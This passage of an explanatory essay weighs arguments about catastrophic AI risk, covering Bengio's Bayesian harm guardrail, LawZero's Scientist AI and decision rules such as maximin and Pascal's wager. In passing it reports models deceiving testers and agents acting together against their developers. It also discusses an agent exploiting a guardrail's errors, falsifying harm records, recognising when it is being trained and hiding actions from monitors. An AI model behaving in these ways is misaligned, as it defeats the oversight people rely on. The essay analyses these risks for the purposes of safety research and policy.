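None of this establishes that people couldn't recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligent system. But the safety record of aircraft can't settle the question, because a superintelligent system might try to prevent people from repairing it, and an aircraft can't.

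### A committee of theories

Bengio has also tried to work out what an assurance might look like. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he, Cohen and colleagues consider a guardrail that checks every action an AI system proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is hard to determine because it depends on how the world works, and many theories about that may fit the available data.

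They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages their predictions, the others may outvote the one who correctly foresees a disaster. If it follows whoever predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger, but one person with unfounded fears could block everything. The guardrail therefore has to account for both how much harm a theory predicts and how plausible the theory is.

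A theory here is a full description of how the data arise. It gives a probability for every possible observation, and also for harm if the system takes a certain action in a certain situation. The theory's prior is how plausible it seems before anyone looks at the data, and its posterior is how plausible it is afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

Posterior of a theory = prior × probability of the data under that theory ÷ the sum of these products over all theories

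The cautious choice is the theory for which the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm is largest. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and once there is enough data, the following bound holds:

True probability of harm ≤ probability of harm under the cautious theory

Suppose theories A, B and C each have a prior of one third. The data had a probability of 14% under A, 5% under B and 1% under C. Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are in the ratio 14:5:1.

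| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm from the action | Posterior × probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

C is the cautious choice because it has the largest product, so the bound is 60%. The last column adds up to the average probability of harm, about 4%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would let the action through if it used the average and block it if it used the bound. If C is true, the average greatly understates the probability of harm.

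Now suppose new data arrive that had a 50% probability under A and B but only 10% under C. The posteriors become about 73%, 26% and 1%. The product for C falls to 0.6%, below B's 1%, so B becomes the cautious choice. The bound drops to 4%, and the guardrail allows the action.

That is the right decision if A or B is true. But if C is true, the new data were misleading, and the guardrail has approved an action with a 60% chance of causing harm. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it guarantees the bound only after some unspecified amount of data. It also assumes that the observations are independent samples from a source that never changes, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. An AI system that acts in the world changes what it will observe next.

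They therefore prove another bound that doesn't need this assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by their posteriors and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the probability that the guardrail never drops the true theory is at least 1 − δ.

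In the example, a 90% assurance means δ is 10%, so α must be below 3.3%. With α at 3%, the guardrail keeps C at first but drops it after the new data, and the bound falls from 60% to 4% as before. A 99% assurance requires α below 0.33%. With α at 0.3%, C stays in the set even when its posterior is 1%, so the guardrail continues to block the action. A stronger guarantee therefore requires a guardrail that blocks more actions, including many harmless ones.

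This problem gets worse as the number of theories grows. If there were a million equally plausible theories instead of three, a 99% assurance would require α to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to account for almost any alarming theory unless the data had nearly refuted it.

### From the theorem to a real guardrail

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple simulation. A program chose repeatedly among ten actions and learned from the rewards, but a reward that was too large ended the game. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail and setting.

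With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simulation shows that the guardrail can work, but not that the extra mathematics makes it more useful than averaging.

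It also illustrates a limit of checking actions one at a time. Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly if it allowed a 10% risk on every turn, because over 25 turns that risk compounds to a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The most important assumption is that the guardrail considers the true theory and gives it a prior above zero. If it doesn't, the system may settle on the theory that best fits the data and still be completely wrong about harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft, argues that checking this assumption for a system with many uses would be as hard as the original safety problem. That seems somewhat too strong, because people can test a set of theories by how well they predict ordinary events. But good predictions of ordinary events are weak evidence about unprecedented situations, where people most need the bound.

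Bengio and colleagues list further problems they haven't solved. Nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly for a realistic number of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Nobody has a satisfactory way to turn an ordinary sentence about what counts as harm into something with a definite probability. And as long as records of harm are accurate, data can't distinguish a theory about when harm occurs from a theory about when people record it. A guardrail that keeps both theories might prevent the first attempt to falsify the records, but only if falsifying them counts as harm under the true theory.

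The forum post *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which shares the paper's title, gives the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The proofs would support part of that argument, but people would have to defend the assumptions behind them in other ways.

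### Scientist AI

A guardrail of this kind needs a trustworthy predictor, and Bengio doesn't think the usual training produces one. He compares it to training an actor, who first learns to imitate people and then to please them. He would prefer to train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say without copying them.

Bengio and his co-authors set out a design for such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. They hope it could help scientists, act as a guardrail for AI agents, and help people build smarter AI more safely. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, launched in June 2025 to develop it, with more than a dozen researchers and $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting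 to deceive humans*.

LawZero's most substantial result so far is a theoretical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The proposed training differs from ordinary training in two main ways. First, the training data would separate facts from claims. If a candidate in a job interview says "I agree with you", the system would learn that the candidate said so, and would estimate separately whether it was true or whether the candidate just wanted the job. Second, training would never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers, so it could predict the effects of its own predictions but would get no reward for causing some effects rather than others.

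They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind a guardrail, it would make some serious harm more likely than a set limit allows. Their main theorem can be written in simplified form:

Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of performance on the training objective, among predictors that are randomly initialised. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

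Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that C is small because training doesn't directly reward this pattern.

LawZero's argument, like MIRI's claim that most possible goals would be disastrous, starts from what is rare among the possibilities, but training could favour the rare ones. LawZero deals with this openly by including C in the formula, but still has to show that C is small. If C were a billion in the example above, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 100%.

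The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system, or groups of predictors that interact. It also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, which companies would probably want to build. It can't establish that the data contain enough information to recognise every serious hazard. The method for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

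The theorem also offers no reassurance about the systems companies sell today, because companies train them by rewarding results. But it gives a reason to doubt that control is impossible, since it describes at least one design that might work and what researchers would have to check.

LawZero has done experiments too, but those on its research page don't test a working Scientist AI. In one, researchers disturbed the internal calculations of existing language models and asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances during training, the researchers discuss whether a model might use it to recognise that it is being trained. That would matter to anyone who tests ordinary models, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a predictor without goals is feasible.

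Size is a further obstacle. Bengio told The Guardian, according to TRT World, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero can't afford to train a system on the scale of the leading companies' models, so it plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a full-sized version. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero is for now trying to build a tool that could be attached to existing models. It hopes to work with AI companies, but Bengio admitted, according to Infobae, that most of the leading ones are still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

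## When is "it cannot be ruled out" reason enough to act?

People who say that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe may be making a very weak claim or a fairly strong one. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. This excludes almost nothing, not even a chatbot making the Moon disappear. An event is epistemically possible if it is also consistent with everything people know. That rules out the Moon example but still allows countless disasters for which nobody has any evidence, such as a new food colouring that makes everyone infertile after fifty years. A scenario is credible only if there is evidence, or a well-supported theory, of how the disaster could come about.

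Only credible scenarios can guide policy, because some catastrophe is possible whatever people do. The philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule under which people must prevent anything that could possibly lead to a catastrophe, and objected that the preventive measure could possibly lead to one too. For example, an AI system might wipe out humanity, but so might a plague that only an AI system could have cured. The rule would therefore require people both to stop AI research and to continue it.

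Supporters of precaution generally accept that a threat must be realistic to justify action. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several names they have given this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Even SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the environmental network behind one of the strictest versions of the principle, bases its call to act on "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" that gives good reason to believe a technology may be harmful.

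It is harder to say how much evidence makes a threat credible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the approach of the bioethicist David Resnik, who considers factors such as whether a threat fits with established knowledge, resembles known cases and has any precedent. He doesn't require a probability, and he accepts that a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen.

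By these tests, loss of control over AI is a credible threat. Developers already build systems that pursue goals, testers have caught models deceiving them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are a precedent for AI systems acting together against their developers' intentions. Extinction is less well supported because it requires many further steps that nobody has observed.

### Expected loss

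Once a threat is credible, people need a rule for deciding what to do about it. The most familiar one uses expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A measure is worthwhile if:

Cut in probability × loss > cost of the measure

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applied this rule to a new research institute in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that summer and immediately announced that he was turning to AI safety. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.1% of the world's population).

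The cost is small by comparison. Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute started with ten million dollars from the foundation Coefficient Giving. If it reduced the risk by one in a thousand, that would be about $1.25 per expected life saved. If it reduced the risk by only one in a million, it would save about 8,000 lives in expectation for roughly $1,250 each, which is still very cheap. At one in a billion, each expected life saved would cost more than a million dollars, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

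Gowers's calculation works only if the institute cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If it removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, the expected saving would be 800,000 lives. Gowers offers no evidence for either figure and presents the 0.1% as a hypothetical. He joined the panel because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and he calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He adds that Tsimerman himself expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more than mathematics.

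Still, the example shows how someone can justify a cheap measure without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 20%, as long as the measure has a reasonable chance of reducing it. Supporters of an expensive measure would need much better evidence about what it would achieve. A policy that cost a trillion dollars and achieved the same 0.1-point cut would cost about $125,000 per expected life saved, or $125 million if it achieved a thousandth of that cut.

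The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if people may learn more later, they should attach extra value to options they can still reverse. Suppose that going ahead with a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 80. The expected value is 9 − 8 = 1, so going ahead looks slightly better than doing nothing. Now suppose that waiting for a year of research would mean losing 2 in benefits but would reveal whether the technology is safe. People could then go ahead only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 9 − 2 = 7.

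The case for waiting in this example depends on what the research can reveal, and it doesn't require anyone to be especially afraid of risk. If the research revealed nothing and people went ahead anyway, the expected value would be −1. So if Irving is right that the most important questions about AI will stay open, this argument gives less support to the pause he wants.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody knows them, but it can lead to absurd choices when people do know something about them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin, the decision-maker must choose the first because 6 is better than 5, even if they are 99% sure that the second would yield 15.

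The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to situations that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
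4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives insurance as an everyday example and thinks the rule also fits climate change. Few people would deny that extinction from advanced AI is unacceptable. The lack of any agreed probability for it arguably meets the condition about knowledge, and the evidence above makes loss of control, at least, a realistic possibility.

It is much less clear that people care little about what they would give up. Bengio would accept slower medical progress, but someone with an incurable disease might not. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, but a world without advanced AI would still face pandemics and nuclear war. If extinction is a realistic worst outcome with or without advanced AI, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

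Cautious rules can also contradict one another. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do no good, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin recommends doing nothing.

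Another rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer. Regret is the difference between the outcome people get and the best one they could have got in the same circumstances. If they treat the lake needlessly or in vain, the regret is 5. If they do nothing when treatment would have saved it, the regret is 12 − 5 = 7. Treatment has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule recommends it. Both recommendations are cautious in different ways, and *better safe than sorry* doesn't help anyone choose between them. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

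### Weak and strong precaution

Most versions of the precautionary principle share a structure that Manson described in 2002. They combine a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, people should take a certain precaution. The versions differ in how they specify each part.

| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
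|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Harm to human health or the environment | There is a threat, but science hasn't fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents |
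| Bengio on AGI experiments (2024) | An AGI that nobody controls | There is a non-trivial risk | Avoid the experiment everywhere |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle, from a United Nations conference, is weak. It excludes one bad argument for delay, that the science is not fully certain, but leaves governments to decide which measures are worth their cost. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the stronger Wingspread version at a conference in 1998. Under that version, an activity has to wait when the evidence is poor, whereas under the usual rules it could continue.

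Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers usually have a threshold lower than certainty in mind, as with new medicines. Critics often assume that developers would have to prove with certainty that a product is safe, which would end most innovation. The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns, because a company that may sell a product until somebody shows that it is dangerous has a reason not to look for dangers. Requiring the company to show that the product is safe gives it a reason to investigate.

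In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) turn the argument from uncertainty into a legal one. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. Even if courts accepted this, they would still have to decide how much regulation the obligation requires.

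The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer that sort of question by requiring precautions to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A version of the precautionary principle is consistent if it doesn't also recommend against its own remedy. Manson's rule about possible catastrophes fails this test. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the measures that a consistent version recommends.

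Steel recommends setting a safety target and then requiring as little evidence as possible without making the precautionary principle inconsistent. Suppose the target is to avoid losing control of AI. If an imaginable story were enough evidence, the principle could support arguments both for and against regulation, because people can imagine dangers from regulation too. If the principle required a plausible mechanism and some supporting observations, it might recommend a measure such as outside testing without also recommending against it. If it required proof that a catastrophe was coming, it would be consistent but useless, because the proof would probably arrive too late. Steel's approach explains why the argument from uncertainty requires credible scenarios but not a prediction.

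### What the scientists' words imply

The concerned scientists rarely name the rule they use, but their wording often implies one. The Asilomar principle about expected impact restates the expected-loss rule, as does Selman's remark about small probabilities of very large harms. Hinton appeals to the weak precautionary principle when he says that nobody knows what will happen and that people should therefore be cautious. He moves towards expected loss when he adds that 10% is not unreasonable. Chan and colleagues also use the weak principle, with something like Steel's proportionality, since they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

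Bengio moves between several rules. He relies on expected loss when he says even a low-probability event deserves attention if the stakes are high enough. When he demands very strong evidence before people conclude there is nothing to worry about, he places the burden of proof where the Wingspread statement does. He comes close to maximin when he says the gains from faster progress are "not worth much" compared with the risk of everyone dying. These rules often lead to the same recommendation, but someone who rejects one may still accept another, so it isn't always clear what a critic has to refute.

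### Does decision theory lead to the precautionary principle?

Bengio claims that scientific decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle". In standard decision theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Very large losses count heavily in this average, so it often makes sense to avoid even a small chance of one. It would also be a mistake to ignore a 5% risk just because the harm isn't certain. Bengio is right in the sense that standard decision theory supports the weak version of this principle whenever people have usable probabilities.

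Stronger versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved this for several precise forms of the principle in 2006. Critics replied that his proofs didn't cover cases in which people can't compare probabilities or values, where precaution matters most. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), the philosopher Rush Stewart extended the proofs to such cases, and he mentions whether to slow AI research as an example of severe uncertainty.

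One rule Stewart examines, in simplified form, forbids choosing an option that is substantially more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative, unless the chance is negligible. He proves that anyone who follows this rule cannot accept any trade-off in which the more dangerous option is permissible. People accept such trade-offs all the time. For example, parents drive their children to birthday parties, although the children would be safer at home.

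The proof is short because the rule amounts to *never* and the trade-off to *at least once*, which contradict each other. A defender of precaution could reply that, unlike with a car crash, no benefit could justify a substantially higher chance of extinction. That position is consistent, but it is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from decision theory. Bengio doesn't seem to hold it, since he writes that any rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons of each choice.

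Stewart also examines a rule under which two options are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose two policies each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably be extinction under the first and the death of half of humanity under the second. Almost anyone would prefer the second policy, but under the rule the two are equally acceptable. This is less of a problem for Bengio, because a supporter of precaution can drop the part of the rule about equal chances.

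Stewart then describes a way to combine precaution with expected utility when nobody knows the probabilities. People start with a range of probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. They keep only the options that are best under at least one of those probabilities. Of these, they choose the one with the highest expected value when they assume the least favourable probability for each. The values in this example are invented, and the probability that AI is dangerous ranges from 0.1% to 20%.

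| Option | Value if AI is safe | Value if AI is dangerous | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −1,000 | 9 | −192 |
| Slow down | 6 | −10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Ban | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Maximin selects the ban, because −6 is the least bad of the three worst outcomes. Stewart's method discards the ban, because another option is better at every probability in the range. It keeps the other two options, because going ahead is best at 0.1% and slowing down is best at 20%. It then chooses slowing down, whose lowest expected value is 2.8, compared with −192 for going ahead. But if the evidence allowed probabilities of up to 90%, slowing down would have an expected value of −8.4 at 90%, and the method would choose the ban.

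If people agree on a single probability, Stewart's method gives the same answer as standard decision theory. The less they know, the more it resembles maximin. His method is probably the best defense of Bengio's claim, although it involves more than the standard theory and its result depends on which probabilities people consider reasonable. Other philosophers, including Paul Bartha, reverse the steps and avoid catastrophe first, which is closer to the strong principle.

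In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people dislike not knowing the probabilities, so they assume unfavourable ones. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know exactly how likely they are. If researchers ever agreed that the risk from AI was, say, 1%, the first group would have no further reason for special caution, but the second would still want more caution than the expected loss alone could justify.

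### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) looked for a slogan to remind people how to treat unlikely disasters. The title means that the greater the potential damage, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously. Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was posing risks in the present. He thought *Nature* could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty required.

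Price bases the slogan on the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument about the consequences of error. Emergency room doctors treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. When one mistake would be much worse than the other, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from the side that risks making it. Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what would happen if they were wrong.

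A simple formula shows how this works. If a false alarm and a missed danger each have a known cost, people should act when:

Probability of danger > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure. Douglas's argument therefore fits well with expected loss. The formula also implies that there is no single threshold for acting on AI risk, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the precaution. The threshold is extremely low if a false alarm wastes a few research grants, and higher if it leads people to give up a technology that would have cured cancer.

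Price illustrates the danger of overconfidence with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather and argued for hours against a launch. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers he asked put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

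A tiny estimate of AI risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a million but admits a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or roughly 500 times the original figure. Price suspects that many people who dismiss the danger haven't allowed for the chance that they are wrong. He acknowledges that the Challenger engineers had built the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has built AGI. He also acknowledges that leading AI experts disagree about the danger.

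Price bases his acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day, so if there are about three serious accidents a year, roughly one in every 10 million flights has one. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The comparison is crude because a flight lasts a few hours and there are millions of them a year, while it isn't obvious what counts as one use of a superintelligent system. A plane crash also kills a few hundred people at most, while human extinction would kill eight billion, so even a one-in-10-million chance of it means 800 expected deaths.

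No developer could show that an advanced AI system met Price's standard of a risk below one in 10 million, since even under ideal conditions that would take about 30 million tests without a failure. If the standard were a condition for building AI, it would therefore amount to a ban. It works better as a condition for ignoring the danger. People who can't show that the risk is that low should continue to study it, but they don't have to accept every proposed precaution.

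### Pascal's wager

If the bar for acting is very low, the argument from uncertainty is open to the objection that it is a new form of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain an eternity in heaven if they were right. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument works however weak the evidence for God is. Many people think the reasoning must be flawed for that reason.

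The same thing can happen with finite numbers if they are large enough. Suppose someone claims that a strange ritual has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten million billion future lives. The expected benefit is ten million lives, so the ritual looks better than a medical programme that would certainly save one million. If listeners reply that the probability is a thousand times lower, the person can claim that the ritual would save a thousand times as many lives. The most extravagant claim ends up with the highest expected benefit, because the number of lives can grow without limit and nobody can measure such small probabilities.

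An argument that relies on a tiny probability can also be matched by an opposite one. Pascal's reasoning applies equally to a god who punishes belief, and the ritual might have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the same number of people. The decision then depends on which tiny probability is larger, which nobody knows. Arguments about AI are open to this objection when they count the trillions of people who might live in the future, because with so many lives at stake, almost any probability of saving them seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

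Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny. He cites the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and writes that 5% is "not Pascal's wager territory". He adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because many harms short of extinction are also unacceptable. This is a good answer if the survey figure is roughly right, because a 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

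Even if Bengio's figure is much too high, Pascal's problem does not return. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that forecasts are scattered because "we are clueless", and that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Their estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is less than a tenth of 5%, but still much greater than the risk engineers would allow for a bridge or an aircraft.

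The reply is weaker if survey answers carry no information, as Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism suggests. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, which were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who saw such a chart might give the experts only a 1% chance of being right. If the experts' answer is 5%, and the risk is zero if they are wrong, the overall risk is still 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For the overall risk to be one in a million, the person would have to give the experts only one chance in 50,000 of being right.

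This calculation proves less than it seems to, because it would work equally well for astrologers. If they announced a 5% chance of disaster, and someone gave them a 1% chance of being right, the result would again be one in 2,000. People don't usually reason this way about astrologers, because they know of no way the stars could cause the disaster. So Bengio can't rely on the survey alone, and he also appeals to "rational but not fully quantitative arguments" about how a catastrophe might happen.

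Given the doubts about the 5% estimate, Bengio can no longer say that the risk is known to be substantial, but he can still reply that nobody has shown it to be tiny and that an unreliable estimate is different from a low one. That reply is enough to reject the comparison with Pascal, whose critics object to acting on a probability that is tiny or has nothing to support it. It doesn't establish how much people should give up to reduce the risk.

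Pascal's problem can arise even when a risk is large, if the proposed measure hardly reduces it. Suppose the risk is 5% and someone asks for a billion dollars for a project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. The project would save less than one life in expectation, so the size of the risk doesn't make it a good use of money. Gowers's 0.1% is far larger than one in a billion, but it is hypothetical, so a donor should ask what the institute's research could realistically change.

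### Thresholds for an unknown probability

A rule that governments take precautions once a risk passes a certain threshold can fail when the risk is hard to estimate. The philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) explains why in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, which discusses a different danger, that people might mistreat AI systems that are sentient, meaning that they can have good or bad experiences. Some philosophers want people to protect any system with a significant probability of sentience. But theories of consciousness disagree so deeply that any estimate of that probability has a large margin of error. If the margin extends to both sides of the threshold, nobody can tell whether the rule applies.

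Avoiding uncertain cases altogether doesn't solve the problem. Several philosophers have proposed that developers should not build any AI system whose sentience is in doubt. McClelland replies that people disagree about which systems those are. Some are confident that today's language models aren't conscious, while others consider it an open question.

Both difficulties apply to catastrophic risk. If a government decided to act when the probability of extinction passed 5%, the superforecasters would say that the threshold hadn't been reached, and half of the surveyed AI researchers would say that it had. A ban on systems that might escape control would produce a dispute about which systems these are, since LeCun and Bengio could both support the ban but disagree about every system it was supposed to cover.

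The difficulty is much smaller when the threshold is low. Almost every published estimate is above Price's one in 10 million, so people can agree that the risk passes that level without agreeing on how large it is. With a threshold of 5%, estimates fall on both sides. A rule for starting cheap precautions can therefore work under deep uncertainty, but a rule for starting expensive ones is hard to apply because they need a higher threshold.

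McClelland suggests replacing the question of whether an AI system is conscious, which nobody can answer, with one that researchers can make progress on. They can ask whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. For catastrophic risk, they could similarly ask whether a system can copy itself to other computers, recognise when it is being tested or hide its actions from its monitors. Testers can investigate these abilities without estimating the probability of extinction, but somebody still has to decide which are dangerous enough to justify a precaution.

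## Does uncertainty also count against precaution?

An opponent of precaution can make nearly the same argument as Bengio. Experts disagree about what would happen if governments slowed or stopped AI development. Nobody knows how to ensure a good outcome, and some bad outcomes are irreversible, such as a lasting dictatorship under whichever state kept developing AI, or a pandemic that better science would have stopped. The opponent can conclude that people should want very strong evidence that restraint is safe before they adopt it.

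This opponent doesn't have to believe that AI is safe. They can accept everything Bengio says about uncertainty and apply it to both options.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general version of this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He accepts the weak precautionary principle but attacks the strong one, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Regulation has risks of its own. If a government holds back new medicines until they meet a very strict standard, it protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die because they can't get good ones. If it rejects nuclear power, people may burn more coal. A government that applied the strong principle consistently could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating, so Sunstein calls the principle paralysing.

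He thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle to only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, and forget that a change in one place has effects elsewhere. People can easily picture a machine takeover, but they can't identify who was harmed because a cure arrived ten years late. The bias can also favour development, because developers see the revenue they would lose next year more clearly than a disaster that has never happened.

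Steel's requirement that a threat be credible doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because it excludes only invented dangers of regulation, and Sunstein's examples involve real ones. Still, Sunstein would let regulators concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes when those outcomes are terrible and nobody can assign probabilities to them. The regulators would have to consider the drawbacks of their measures, including any catastrophes the measures might cause. Bengio could accept that rule, but he would then have to examine the harms of restraint one by one.

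### What delay costs

Critics in technology policy worry most about lost benefits. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that a society that plans around worst-case outcomes will miss out on the best ones. He would let people experiment freely and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warning that precautionary rules would slow the development and use of AI, and therefore economic growth and social progress.

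Both works predate ChatGPT and deal mostly with ordinary uses of technology, where a mistake hurts a limited number of people and people can correct it. A rule that covered only the most powerful new systems would not affect most of those uses. Thierer's exception is also close to the position of Bengio, who offers what he calls a compelling case that AI could be dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers much larger benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during surgery but won't live long without it.

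In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If its launch succeeded, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, if:

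(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold changes a great deal if we assume a shorter life expectancy or apply a discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Yearly discount | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
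| 60 years | None | 33% |
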